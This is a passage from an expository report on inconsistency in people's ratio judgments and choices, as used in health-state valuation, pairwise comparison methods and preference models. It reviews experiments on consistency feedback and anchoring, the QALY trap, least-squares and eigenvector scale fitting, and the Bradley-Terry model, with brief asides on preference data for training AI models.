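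*Experimental evaluation of the effectiveness of an interactive inconsistency correction* (Antoniades and Ishizaka, 2014) reports an experiment in which 31 people were prompted to revise inconsistent answers. The participants compared five ways of getting from Portsmouth to Gatwick airport, then the distances from Portsmouth to five other cities. If a participant's consistency ratio was too high, an analyst invited them to revise their most inconsistent answer, then the next, until the ratio fell below 0.1 or they did not want to change any more. Consistency improved for 22 people on the transport question and 18 on the distances. The others were already consistent enough or chose not to revise.

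The distances have correct answers. The original ranking was closest to the correct distances for 20 people, the revised ranking for nine, and an automatic correction for two. Antoniades and Ishizaka conclude that revising is not worth the effort. However, 13 people revised nothing, so their two rankings were the same. If all 13 are among the 20, the revised ranking was closest for nine of the other 18 people and the original for seven, a difference too small to favour either.

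Prompts may also work less well on long lists, since the students in Bureš and colleagues' experiment became more consistent only with five or fewer criteria.

### Letting people withdraw an answer

Health researchers have tried a simpler kind of feedback that checks only the order of people's answers. In *Valuation of the EQ-5D-5L with composite time trade-off for the German population*, Ludwig, Graf von der Schulenburg and Greiner (2017) interviewed 200 people, half of whom used a modified version of the standard questionnaire. After valuing ten health states by time trade-off, this half saw the states ranked according to their answers. Participants could flag any answer that seemed wrong, which the researchers could then remove from the data, but participants could not replace it with a new one.

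The feedback reduced the proportion of inconsistent answers, but some reduction is expected when people can withdraw answers that look out of place. Before the feedback, the proportion was already lower in the modified version than in the standard one, perhaps because the researchers made two other changes at the same time. They decided to keep the feedback for Germany's full valuation study.

Seeing a ranking can help someone notice that they have valued a mild condition below the worst possible one, but it cannot reveal inconsistent ratios between answers that are in the right order. For example, the conflicting answers about blindness at the start of the report would produce a sensible ranking.

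Withdrawing answers also loses information, although people seem to use the option sparingly. In *Time trade-off with someone to live for*, respondents flagged 445 answers, with a median of one each, and 179 flagged none.

### Revising choices that break a rule

All these procedures assume that people accept the rule their answers break. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this assumption with 110 people, mostly students, who chose between gambles for real money. Participants first decided which rules could be used to make choices for them. One rule was that someone who picks an option from a set of three should still pick it when one of the other two is removed. About 85% of people accepted each of the six standard rules, but only about 10% accepted rules that required the opposite.

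Participants then made their own choices and saw where these conflicted with the rules they had accepted. For example, someone might choose a 20% chance of $10 over either a 40% chance of $6 or a 20% chance of $7, but choose the 40% chance of $6 when the $7 gamble was not offered. The $7 gamble is clearly worse than the $10 one, so removing it should not change the choice. People could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave the conflict unresolved.

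The table shows what they did, as a percentage of conflicts. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding and because a few people did something else, such as changing a choice without resolving the conflict.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices | Dropped rule | Left as it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Ignore the removal of an option you did not pick | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
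| If you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer A to C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore which gamble is mixed equally into both options | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Keep your preference when both options are mixed with the same gamble | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Pick the gamble with the better chance of a high prize, however high you set the bar | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

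When people resolved a conflict, they usually kept the rule and changed their choices. But some people may follow whatever rule they are shown. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the test online with 500 people, using the rule about mixing both options with the same gamble. People changed their choices to fit this rule in 31% of conflicts, and changed them to fit the opposite rule at the same rate. Feedback on health judgments could produce the same compliance, so a change towards consistency does not prove that people agree with the reason for it.

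Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. Only two standard rules were reliably more likely than their opposites to lead people to change their choices: the rule about removing an option and the rule about preferring A to C. The rule about making the same choice each time could not be tested fairly because there were too few conflicts with its opposite.

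Bayle and colleagues then ran an online test of the rule about removing an option, with 451 people. On average, people corrected 21% of their violations of the rule and 7% of their violations of its opposite. In the original laboratory data, the averages were 71% and 17%, so the effect was real but much smaller online. Baron's later experiments were also online, but his participants could see their own answers and had only three numbers to reconcile.

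Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may correct violations of simple rules but fail to recognize violations of complex ones. Another possible explanation they give is that people reject some of the rules. Bayle and colleagues cite experiments by Humphrey and Kruse in which people kept violating the rule about mixing both options with the same gamble even after reading arguments for it. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of studies have tried to find out whether such violations are mistakes or intentional.

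People can also become more consistent as they repeat a task. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports that, for most of the rules it tested, fewer people broke the rule in the last round of repeated choices than in the first. The share who broke the rule about removing an option fell by 29 percentage points. Any test of feedback therefore needs a control group that repeats the task without feedback.

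Too many prompts may wear people out. In one version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people had to pay $1 to make their own choice instead of following a rule. They accepted more rules and so faced more conflicts. They left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity to revise and 65% at the last. An analyst who finds many inconsistencies should therefore start with the ones that matter most to the decision.

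## Whether consistent answers express what people value

An interviewer can get someone to change an answer from 35% to 24% by pointing out that their other two answers were 40% and 60%, and that 40% of 60% is 24%. The new answer is consistent with the other two, but that doesn't make it closer to how bad the person thinks blindness in one eye is. The person may have reconsidered the question or just accepted the arithmetic.

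### The case for repair

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) gives the classic defence of asking people to revise inconsistent answers. They concede that an analyst would be "in a mess" if a client held unalterable views that contradicted each other, but say that people are usually unsure of some of their answers. Keeney and Raiffa's clients were mostly experts, so Baron and colleagues wanted to know whether the claim also holds for people more like the general public. Essentially all of the 22 people they interviewed were willing to try to be consistent, though not all succeeded.

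Baron and colleagues argue that inconsistent answers cannot all be valid. That is hard to dispute, but the corrected answers could still be wrong.

To judge whether consistent answers express what people value, researchers check whether different methods agree. If each person has an internal scale that each method distorts differently, removing the distortions should bring the results closer together. So if training people to be consistent makes their answers on the analog scale and the person trade-off agree more, that suggests both methods reflect a common scale.

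Agreement seems to have improved after the interviews because people gave lower marks on the analog scale, not because their ratios became more consistent. In Baron and colleagues' regression, the drop in analog marks was the only reliable predictor (p = 0.011). The regression also included the drop in average badness on the person trade-off and the drop in ratio inconsistency on each method.

Baron and colleagues take this as a sign that training corrected marks that had been too high. But the marks started out above the person trade-off figures, so lowering them for any reason would narrow the gap, even if people did it just to please the interviewer.

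The changes were also small. The average mark for blindness fell from 59 to 57, while the person trade-off figure rose from 40 to 41. The reversed person trade-off did not come reliably closer to either of the other methods. The regression included at most 22 people, so a modest benefit from ratio consistency could have gone undetected. The result therefore weakens the argument from agreement but does not refute it.

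### Preferences made while answering

The psychologist Paul Slovic doubts that people always have an internal scale to find. His paper *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews evidence that people often work out their preferences while answering, and that the form of the question shapes the result.

One of his examples comes from the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where people considered two bets with chips worth 25 cents each:

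| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer | 11 in 12 to win 12 chips | 1 in 12 to lose 24 chips |
| Riskier | 2 in 12 to win 79 chips | 10 in 12 to lose 5 chips |

Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when they named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, about 88% asked more for the riskier one. Of the people who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the one they had turned down. Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little, but focus more on the probabilities when choosing.

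The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a flaw in the experiments that had found preference reversals. They listed 13 objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed a study to address them, but the reversals persisted.

Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman later investigated the cause of the conflict by also offering people a sure sum of money. Only 10% of the reversals came from circular choices, while in the other 90% people's prices conflicted with their choices. A check that covers only choices, or only prices, would therefore miss most of these contradictions.

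If people construct values, a survey's designer helps build them. Slovic quotes an earlier article he wrote with Robin Gregory and Sarah Lichtenstein, which compares survey designers to architects rather than archaeologists. Baron and Ubel allow for this view when they say that consistency checks may help people bring their judgments into line with their true values, or construct those values through reflection.

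These two possibilities need different standards. If the value existed beforehand, a check succeeds when the person's answers move towards it. If it did not, we can only ask that the person reflected carefully and that another careful procedure would have led to much the same answer.

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) write in *Constructing Stable Preferences* that most researchers take a middle position, that people construct preferences when they are new to something. Few people have had to compare blindness with death, so people answering health surveys probably construct many of their preferences.

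### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

If people form their values as they answer, their answers could be consistent with each other but still depend on a meaningless starting point. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested this in six experiments. In the first, 55 business students looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. For each product, they said whether they would buy it at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then gave the most they would pay. Some of the answers led to real purchases, so the students had a reason to be honest.

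Students with numbers above the median offered between 57% and 107% more than the others, depending on the product. The table compares the fifth of students with the lowest numbers and the fifth with the highest, with ratios calculated from their average offers.

| Product | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Rare wine ÷ average wine | 1.36 | 1.35 |
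| Trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Keyboard ÷ trackball | 1.86 | 2.13 |

The highest fifth offered about three times as much as the lowest fifth for everything, but both groups valued the rare wine at about 1.35 times the average one. In the other three groups, the ratio was between 1.4 and 1.6. More than 95% of the students priced the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Tripling all of someone's prices leaves every ratio between them unchanged, so no check on those ratios could detect the effect of the social security number.

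Students might have tried to guess the wine's market price, so the next experiments used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. In one experiment, 132 students heard a 30-second scream through headphones. The researchers asked some of them whether they would listen again for 10 cents, others whether they would for 50 cents, and gave a third group no figure. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the noise, and repeated this twice.

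The average price asked was 40 cents in the 10-cent group, 60 cents in the 50-cent group and 44 cents in the group with no figure. All the groups asked for more money for longer sounds, and the ratios between their prices for different durations did not differ reliably from group to group. The gap between the groups did not close over the nine rounds, although people kept hearing the noise.

This experiment also included simple consistency feedback. After each price, the computer asked whether the person would accept 5 cents less, and whether they would accept 5 cents more. If the replies conflicted with the price, it pointed this out and asked the person to reconsider. The starting figure still affected the prices people gave.

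In the third experiment, with 90 students and sounds ten times as long, the order of the questions mattered too. Half the students priced the shortest sound first and half the longest:

| Length of sound | Shortest first | Longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Each column is orderly, but students wanted nearly twice as much for 100 seconds when they priced it first as when they priced it last. Students' first prices were only 37% higher for a sound six times as long ($5.16 against $3.78). Much of the apparent sensitivity to length therefore came from students adjusting later prices to fit their first one.

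Ariely and colleagues think the first answer becomes a precedent. In another experiment, 44 students heard three different noises, each paired with a different starting figure. One group saw 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other saw the same figures in reverse order. By the third noise both groups had seen all three figures, but the group that started at 90 cents still asked for more (63 cents against 45). If students had treated the figures as information about the noise, the order should not have mattered.

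Competition did not remove the effect of the starting figure either. When 53 students bid against each other in small groups for the chance to earn money by listening, bids converged within each group, but to a level that depended on the group's starting figure.

The effect also occurs when no money is involved. In the last experiment, 59 people chose between listening to the noise and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. Those first asked about one minute of noise would put up with 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, while those first asked about three minutes would put up with 162 seconds. Answers to time trade-off or person trade-off questions could depend on an early number in the same way.

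The samples were fairly small and mostly made up of students, and none of the experiments asked for direct ratio judgments. When students ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as a blood test or a spoiled carton of milk, its position did not depend on their starting figure. People may therefore have a steadier idea of how bad one thing is relative to another than of what either is worth in dollars or minutes.

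In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely and colleagues report three studies in which some people had no settled sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

### What inconsistency costs

Another objection is that consistency is the wrong standard. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) argue that we should judge a way of deciding by how well it serves people's goals in their actual surroundings. They looked for evidence that inconsistency harms people.

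The traditional warning about inconsistent preferences is the money pump, in which someone with circular preferences would pay a little to swap each option for a preferred one, and could keep going round until the money ran out. Arkes and colleagues found 107 articles on money pumps and no case of anyone being exploited repeatedly in this way. Of 1,036 articles from a search on preference reversals, only four tested whether reversals cost people anything. In those four, experimenters traded against people's inconsistencies, and the reversals or their costs fell substantially. In one study, reversals fell from 33% to less than 5% after nine rounds.

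Slovic, by contrast, reports experiments that did turn people into money pumps. His cases involved prices that contradicted people's choices, while the search that found no money pumps covered circular choices among three or more options, so the two reviews conflict less than they seem to. Arkes and colleagues also warn that a lack of evidence that inconsistency harms people does not show that it is harmless, since many researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test.

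They also question whether consistent people are better informed. In a study they cite, 125 academics, almost all economists, estimated several probabilities related to prostate cancer screening. The researchers checked whether each person's estimates were consistent with one another and whether they matched the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

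This critique is less damaging to surveys of values than to general claims about rationality. The studies looked for harm to the inconsistent person, but a respondent who contradicts himself in a health survey loses nothing. The harm falls on patients, whose treatment a health service may value at £3,000 or £9,000 depending on which answer it uses. Researchers also cannot check values against medical evidence, because no study can establish how much worse one person ought to find blindness than deafness.

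Arkes and colleagues accept that consistency is valuable where it serves a purpose, and they give courts as an example. In an experiment with two rape cases, 45% of legal professionals found the defendant guilty when the DNA evidence was expressed as conditional probabilities, compared with 32% when it was expressed as numbers of people. Presenting such evidence in the same way at every trial helps courts treat defendants equally. A health service that wants to treat patients equally has a similar reason to avoid values that depend on which comparison its survey included.

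Arkes and colleagues also describe a dinner guest, adapted from an example by the economist Amartya Sen, who leaves the last apple in the basket but would have taken an apple if there had been two. Formally, he breaks the rule that adding an option should not change the choice between the others. But taking the last apple leaves none for the next guest, so it is a different outcome from taking one of two. An interviewer should therefore ask people why they answered as they did before asking them to revise their answers.

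### When people call two lives equal

The hardest case of this kind is the judgment that saving a disabled person's life is worth as much as saving a healthy person's. In Baron and Ubel's first experiment, people judged two different intervals equal in 15% of comparisons when both ended in death, and in 7% to 8% of other comparisons.

People who answered 100 might have rounded up from 97, so the researchers added buttons for 99 and 95 in their second experiment. They also asked people directly whether the two differences were equally large or, in person trade-offs, whether preventing the two changes was equally important. The table shows the results for comparisons that involved saving lives.

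| Condition of the people saved | Method | Answered 100 | Agreed they were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal health or paralysed legs | Direct judgment | 29% | 52% |
| Normal health or paralysed legs | Person trade-off | 47% | 69% |
| Normal health or paralysed arms and legs | Direct judgment | 24% | 43% |
| Normal health or paralysed arms and legs | Person trade-off | 36% | 57% |
| Paralysed legs or paralysed arms and legs | Direct judgment | 32% | 56% |
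| Paralysed legs or paralysed arms and legs | Person trade-off | 36% | 61% |

Equal answers were much more common than in the first experiment, perhaps because asking about equality suggested the idea to some people. But carelessness would not have produced such a regular pattern.

Baron and Ubel consider several explanations for people's equal answers. If people thought disability should never count in medical decisions, they would have given equal answers just as often when both intervals ended in severe paralysis, but in the first experiment they did not. If they thought saving a life outranked every other benefit, they would often have given paralysis the lowest possible score compared with death, but few did. Fairness between patients cannot be the whole explanation, since equal answers also appeared in direct judgments. Baron and Ubel suggest that people have a special rule for saving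 lives, by which everyone counts the same.

People might also have been judging the change instead of the two states. Being rescued from certain death may be about as good as a change can get, whatever condition the person is in afterwards. Baron and Ubel accept that such a judgment could be correct in principle, but they doubt that it usually is, because most people would much rather survive without a disability than with one.

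The patient's condition before the illness also seems to matter. Baron and Ubel cite an experiment by Ubel and Jeff Richardson that compared saving people who would live with paralysed legs and saving people who would live in normal health. When respondents first saw a version in which the first group had been paralysed before falling ill, most gave the two groups equal priority. When everyone had been healthy beforehand, most preferred to save those who would return to normal health. People may object to passing over disabled patients and still think that a treatment's results matter.

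Standard QALY calculations do not separate a treatment's benefit to the individual from the value that society places on providing it. If a year with a certain disability counts as 0.6, giving someone with that disability ten more years of life is worth 6 QALYs, and giving a healthy person ten more years is worth 10. In *Incorporating societal concerns for fairness in numerical valuations of health programmes*, Nord, Pinto and colleagues (1999) separate the two and propose counting a year gained by a disabled or chronically ill person as a full year, as long as that person prefers it to being dead.

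This proposal creates a conflict if values have to add up. If saving a blind person's life is worth as much as saving a sighted person's, blindness must score the same as normal health, and curing it is worth nothing. Ubel, Erik Nord and others call such a conflict a "QALY trap" in *Improving value measurement in cost-effectiveness analysis* (2000). One way out is to treat person trade-offs as measures of social value, which need not be additive. People can then hold both that the two lives have equal value and that a cure for blindness is worth having, so answers that fail the additivity check reflect a moral position rather than a mistake.

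Ubel contributed to both sides of this debate, because he and Baron also wrote a reply. They describe three treatments. Treatment A saves people's lives but leaves them blind, B cures blindness, and C saves people's lives with their sight intact. Suppose people judge that giving A to 10 patients is as valuable as giving C to 10 patients, and that giving B to 10 patients is half as valuable. Counting one point for each patient who gets C, the totals are:

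| Plan | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B, for 10 patients | 10 + 5 = 15 | 10 people alive and sighted |
| C for 14 patients | 14 | 14 people alive and sighted |

The first plan scores higher although it saves four fewer people and leaves the survivors no better off. Baron and Ubel also imagine that the 24 patients do not yet know which group they are in. Each has a 10 in 24 chance of being saved under the first plan and a 14 in 24 chance under the second, so all of them would want the second. A health service that added up these values would choose the plan that is worse for every patient before they know their groups.

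The example shows that an agency should not add equal answers to the value of a cure, but under Nord and colleagues' reading, values need not add. An agency could count A followed by B as one life saved with sight intact, which gives 10 points and makes C the better plan. But it is hard to know which treatments to count together. If surgeons cured the blindness a year later, the agency would have to decide whether the cure was worth 5 points or nothing. Baron and Ubel point out that when values do not add, an agency may be unable to infer anything about a choice without asking people about that choice, although they think such cases may be rare in practice.

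An analyst who needs additive numbers has good reason to exclude equal answers from the calculation, but not to train people to stop giving them. Baron and Ubel suggest asking people who give equal answers whether it doesn't matter what state someone is in after being saved. A person can reply that it matters a great deal and still believe that blind people have an equal claim to rescue. Asking separately how bad blindness is and who should have priority would let people express both views.

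The appeal to social value excuses only failures of additivity. Baron and Ubel insist that ratios must still multiply.

### How to tell repair from compliance

Two tests that Baron and colleagues did not run would help to show whether people had corrected a mistake or merely followed instructions.

To test whether people revised their answers to correct slips or only to go along with the interviewer, researchers could ask the questions again a few weeks later, without showing people their earlier answers, and do the same with a control group that had no feedback. The revised answers should last if the original ones were slips, but the old answers should tend to return if people had only gone along with the interviewer. Stability alone would not settle the question, because an arbitrary first answer can also last once it has become a precedent. Retests would be just as useful for the comparisons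 that developers use to train AI models.

Researchers could test how well the old and new answers predict choices by using cases where the two disagree. The person who first said that one-eye blindness was 35% as bad as being both blind and deaf later lowered this to 24%. Researchers could ask this person to choose between curing 10 people of one-eye blindness and curing 3 people who are both blind and deaf. Under the first answer, the 10 cures are worth 3.5 cures of people who are both blind and deaf, so we would expect the person to choose the 10. Under the second, they are worth only 2.4, so we would expect the person to choose the 3. The answers that better predict many such choices have the stronger claim to express what the person values.

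However, choices are also distorted. Slovic reports that people give the most important attribute more weight when they choose between options than when they match them. The evidence would be stronger if the revised answers predicted both choices and the results of another method, such as time trade-offs.

Researchers could also give people different starting points. Half could first say whether blindness in one eye is more or less than 10% as bad as total blindness, and the other half whether it is more or less than 70% as bad. Everyone would then make their judgments and go through the consistency checks. If the checks bring people closer to their real values, the gap between the two groups' answers should shrink. If the checks only make each person's answers agree with each other, each group's answers should become consistent but stay near its own starting point.

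The computer prompts in the noise experiment came close to this test, and the gap remained. But they compared each price only with others 5 cents away, which could not reveal a bad starting point. Comparing the noise with something unrelated might reveal one. On average, the students in the third experiment ranked missing a bus by a few seconds as more annoying than five minutes of the noise. If a student who ranked them this way wanted $6 to hear the noise but only $2 to miss the bus, an interviewer could point out the conflict, and the student would have to reconsider at least one of the prices.

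A fourth test would adapt Nielsen and Rehbeck's use of opposite rules. Researchers would tell some people that the direct answer should equal the product of the other two, and tell others a plausible but false rule, such as that it should equal their average. They would explain the deception afterwards. If people adopted the false rule as readily as the true one, their revisions would be poor evidence of what they value.

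## Fitting a value scale to inconsistent answers

Even careful respondents leave some conflicts between their answers unresolved, but a health service needs one number for each condition. The analyst therefore has to calculate a single scale from inconsistent answers, usually by finding the one that comes closest to all of them at once.

### Turning ratios into differences

*The Analysis of Subjective Judgment Matrices* (Crawford and Williams, 1985) gives the example of an expert comparing three objects. The expert says A has twice the merit of B, and B three times the merit of C. A should then have six times the merit of C, but the expert says four.

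Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. In base 10, the logs of 2, 3 and 4 are 0.301, 0.477 and 0.602. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.778, which is 0.176 too high. Least squares spreads this gap evenly, lowering the first two logs by 0.059 and raising the third by 0.059. Converting the logs back to ratios gives A 1.75 times the merit of B, B 2.62 times the merit of C, and A 4.58 times the merit of C. These ratios multiply correctly, apart from rounding. The correction formula that Baron used to suggest consistent numbers does the same thing.

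With more items, the analyst looks for the values v that minimize

sum over all pairs of [log aᵢⱼ − (vᵢ − vⱼ)]²

where aᵢⱼ is the judged ratio of item i to item j. If the person has compared every pair, the solution is simple. Each item's score is the geometric mean of its ratios to all the items, including its ratio of 1 to itself.

### Four items and their residuals

In *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method*, Bozóki and Csató (2026) discuss a set of answers about four items, here called P, Q, R and S. Each cell in the table gives the judged ratio of the row's item to the column's item. The last two columns give the geometric mean of each row (the fourth root of its product) and the item's share of the total.

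| | P | Q | R | S | Geometric mean | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.84 | 19% |
| Q | 1/3 | 1 | 1/6 | 2 | 0.58 | 13% |
| R | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2.06 | 46% |
| S | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 22% |

The analyst can then compare each answer with the ratio the fitted scale implies. The next table shows the gap between them, called the residual, as a ratio.

| Comparison | Judged | Fitted | Judged ÷ fitted |
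|---|---|---|---|
| P to Q | 3 | 1.46 | 2.06 |
| R to P | 3 | 2.45 | 1.22 |
| S to P | 2 | 1.19 | 1.68 |
| R to Q | 6 | 3.57 | 1.68 |
| Q to S | 2 | 0.58 | 3.46 |
| R to S | 1 | 2.06 | 0.49 |

The person called Q twice as good as S, but their other answers imply that S is six times as good as Q. By those answers, S is twice as good as P, and P is three times as good as Q. Going through R gives the same ratio.

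Perhaps the person answered this question backwards. Changing the 2 to 1/2 raises S's share from 22% to 30% and makes the answers fit much better. Crawford and Williams measure the fit by summing the squared residuals in logs and dividing by (n − 1)(n − 2)/2, which is 3 for four items. The square root of the result gives a typical error, which the change reduces from a factor of 2.8 to 1.6.

A large residual is a reason to ask the person about that answer, not to change it automatically. The answer that fits worst is not always the mistaken one, as Ishizaka and Siraj's example showed. With only three items, residuals can't single out an answer, because least squares makes all three the same size.

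### The eigenvector alternative

Most users of the analytic hierarchy process fit the scale differently, with a method that its founder, Thomas Saaty, proposed. The weights w satisfy

aᵢ₁w₁ + aᵢ₂w₂ + … + aᵢₙwₙ = λwᵢ

where λ is the largest eigenvalue, the same number that goes into the consistency ratio. Each term on the left estimates item i's weight by way of another item. If Q weighs 15 and P is three times as good, for example, P should weigh 45. The eigenvector method adds up these estimates, while least squares in effect takes their geometric mean. The two methods agree when the answers are consistent, and always agree when there are only three items.

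With four or more items, the eigenvector result can depend on the direction of the question. Suppose people say how many times *worse* one item is instead of how many times better. This inverts every ratio, so it should invert the scale too. It does with geometric means. In the four-item example, however, the eigenvector method gives S 22.7% and P 18.4% with the original wording, but 19.3% and 20.1% with the reversed wording, so the wording changes which of the two is valued more.

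Csató (2022), in *Right-left asymmetry of the eigenvector method*, compared the geometric mean with the right and left eigenvector methods on 18 million simulated sets of judgments. At acceptable levels of inconsistency, the geometric mean fell almost midway between the two eigenvector results. Crawford and Williams added random errors to known scales and checked whether the geometric mean or the eigenvector method came closer to the original scales. The two methods did about equally well when the errors were small. With ten items and large errors, the geometric mean was closer in more than 70% of trials.

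These results favour the geometric mean, but the choice of method often matters less than the answers. In the four-item example, switching methods changes each item's share by at most about 2.4 percentage points, while reversing the one suspicious answer changes S's share by nearly 8 points.

### Comparing research papers

An analyst doesn't need every comparison to fit a scale. Fifteen items have 105 pairs, but least squares gives a unique scale whenever chains of comparisons link all the items (Csató and Bozóki, 2026, *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications*).

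Nuño Sempere tried a simpler method with six researchers in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, 2022) describes how each researcher spent an hour or two comparing 15 pieces of research, from an internet forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. An app asked how many times as valuable one piece was as another. It chose the pairs so that nobody could express a circular preference, but the ratios could still conflict.

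The researchers' answers often contradicted each other. One researcher's answers implied, through a chain of three comparisons, that one document was 400 times as valuable as another, but the direct answer was 33. Another researcher, who was trying hard to be consistent, gave answers that implied a ratio of 10 through one set of comparisons and 50,000 through another. The researchers' scales also differed in width. The best item was worth about 130,000 times as much as the worst on one scale, and about 4 trillion times as much on another.

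To combine conflicting answers, Sempere takes the geometric mean of the ratios from all the chains of answers that run steadily up or down the scale. In one example, a direct answer gives a ratio of 25, a chain of two answers gives 20 and a chain of three gives 60, so the geometric mean is 31. Least squares would give 28, with 6/11 of the weight on the direct answer, 3/11 on the two-answer chain and 2/11 on the three-answer chain. It puts less weight on longer chains because each extra judgment adds error.

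Sempere thought that averaging might remove noise and bring the estimates closer to the truth, or that it might be a case of "garbage in, garbage out". The conflict between 400 and 33 is in the same direction as the inconsistency in the health experiments, where people also understated large ratios when asked directly. If that was typical, the problem was partly bias as well as noise. *Relative value functions*, a later proposal, would record the uncertainties and correlations in such comparisons instead of reducing everything to a single unit.

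### Why fitting removes noise but not bias

Fitting reduces random error because each fitted ratio draws on many answers. Suppose a single answer is typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the errors are independent and average zero in logs. If a person compares every pair of n items, fitting multiplies the typical error in logs by √(2/n). A fitted ratio is then typically off by a factor of 1.33 with four items and 1.2 with ten.

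Fitting does not help when the errors tend to go in the same direction. Suppose A is really a quarter as bad as B, and B is a quarter as bad as C, but a person answers "half" to every question.

| | A as a share of B | B as a share of C | A as a share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Judged | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fitted | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Fitted ÷ true | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.3 |

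The fitted numbers are consistent with each other, but they are all far too high. Fitting improved the third answer and made the other two worse.

More items can make the distortion worse. Suppose there are ten conditions, each half as bad as the next, and a person again answers "half" to every question. The nine answers about neighbouring conditions are now correct, but the other 36 are wrong and outweigh them. On the fitted scale, each condition is 87% as bad as the next, and the mildest is 29% as bad as the worst, when it should be 0.2% as bad.

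A similar pattern occurs in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), which describes a way to weight the criteria for judging a language model's output. A model compares the criteria in pairs, and every "more important" verdict counts as the same fixed ratio. The paper points out that this makes even transitive judgments numerically inconsistent, and proves that the eigenvector method still preserves their order. But if the judgments rank all the criteria without ties, the sizes of the weights depend only on the fixed ratio and the number of criteria, so they don't measure how much more important one criterion is than another.

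An analyst could try to estimate the bias along with the scale. In Fagot's correction for sensory judgments, people multiply every true ratio by the same constant. This model exactly fits the answers of the person who says "half" if the constant is 0.5 and all three conditions are equally bad. But the person would give the same answers by saying "half" regardless of the conditions, in which case the true ratios could be anything. The analyst needs other evidence to decide between these explanations, such as answers to a different form of question.

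### From choices to a scale

Plain choices avoid some of these problems because nobody has to state a ratio. To infer values from choices, analysts usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which Kattner and Gast applied to paintings. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Zermelo described the model in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It gives the probability of choosing A over B as

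P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v_A − v_B))

where v is an option's value. The odds of choosing A are therefore e^(v_A − v_B). If the values are equal, the probability is 50%. If A is higher by 1, the odds are 2.72 to 1, which is a probability of 73%. The analyst usually fits the model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed choices most probable.

As with the paintings, the odds must multiply:

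odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C)

If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, they should choose A over C about 88% of the time. The exact figure depends only slightly on how the random errors are distributed. If they followed a bell curve, it would be 89%.

Suppose the analyst observes 80% instead. With 100 choices for each pair, the gap is only about one and a half standard errors and could easily be chance. With 1,000, it is nearly five standard errors, so there must be another explanation.

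The group may contain people with different values. Suppose 63% of people choose A over B 87% of the time, B over C 87% of the time, and A over C 98% of the time, as the model requires. The other 37% are indifferent and choose at random. The group then chooses A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 80% of the time. These group percentages don't fit the model, even though each person's choices do.

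Careless answers could produce the same totals, if everyone had the first group's preferences but clicked at random 37% of the time. Repeated choices by the same people would help tell these explanations apart, because inconsistency from indifference would be concentrated in the same people each time, while carelessness would affect everyone. A third possibility is that people judge A differently when comparing it with C, perhaps because the comparison draws attention to a different attribute.

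### What choices leave undetermined

Adding 10 to every value doesn't change the differences between values, so it doesn't change the predicted choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of methods for training language models on human preferences, makes the same point about the scores that developers fit to people's choices. Choices among medical conditions can therefore show how far apart the conditions are, but they can show how far a condition is from normal health only if normal health is one of the options.

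The unit of the scale is also arbitrary, because it depends on how noisy the chooser is. A fuller version of the model is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B)/τ)

where u is the person's actual value for an option and τ is the amount of noise. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, write the model this way and then set τ to 1 for simplicity. The table shows what happens when three people all value A exactly 1 unit more than B but differ in noise.

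| Noise (τ) | Chooses A | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 73% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.5 |

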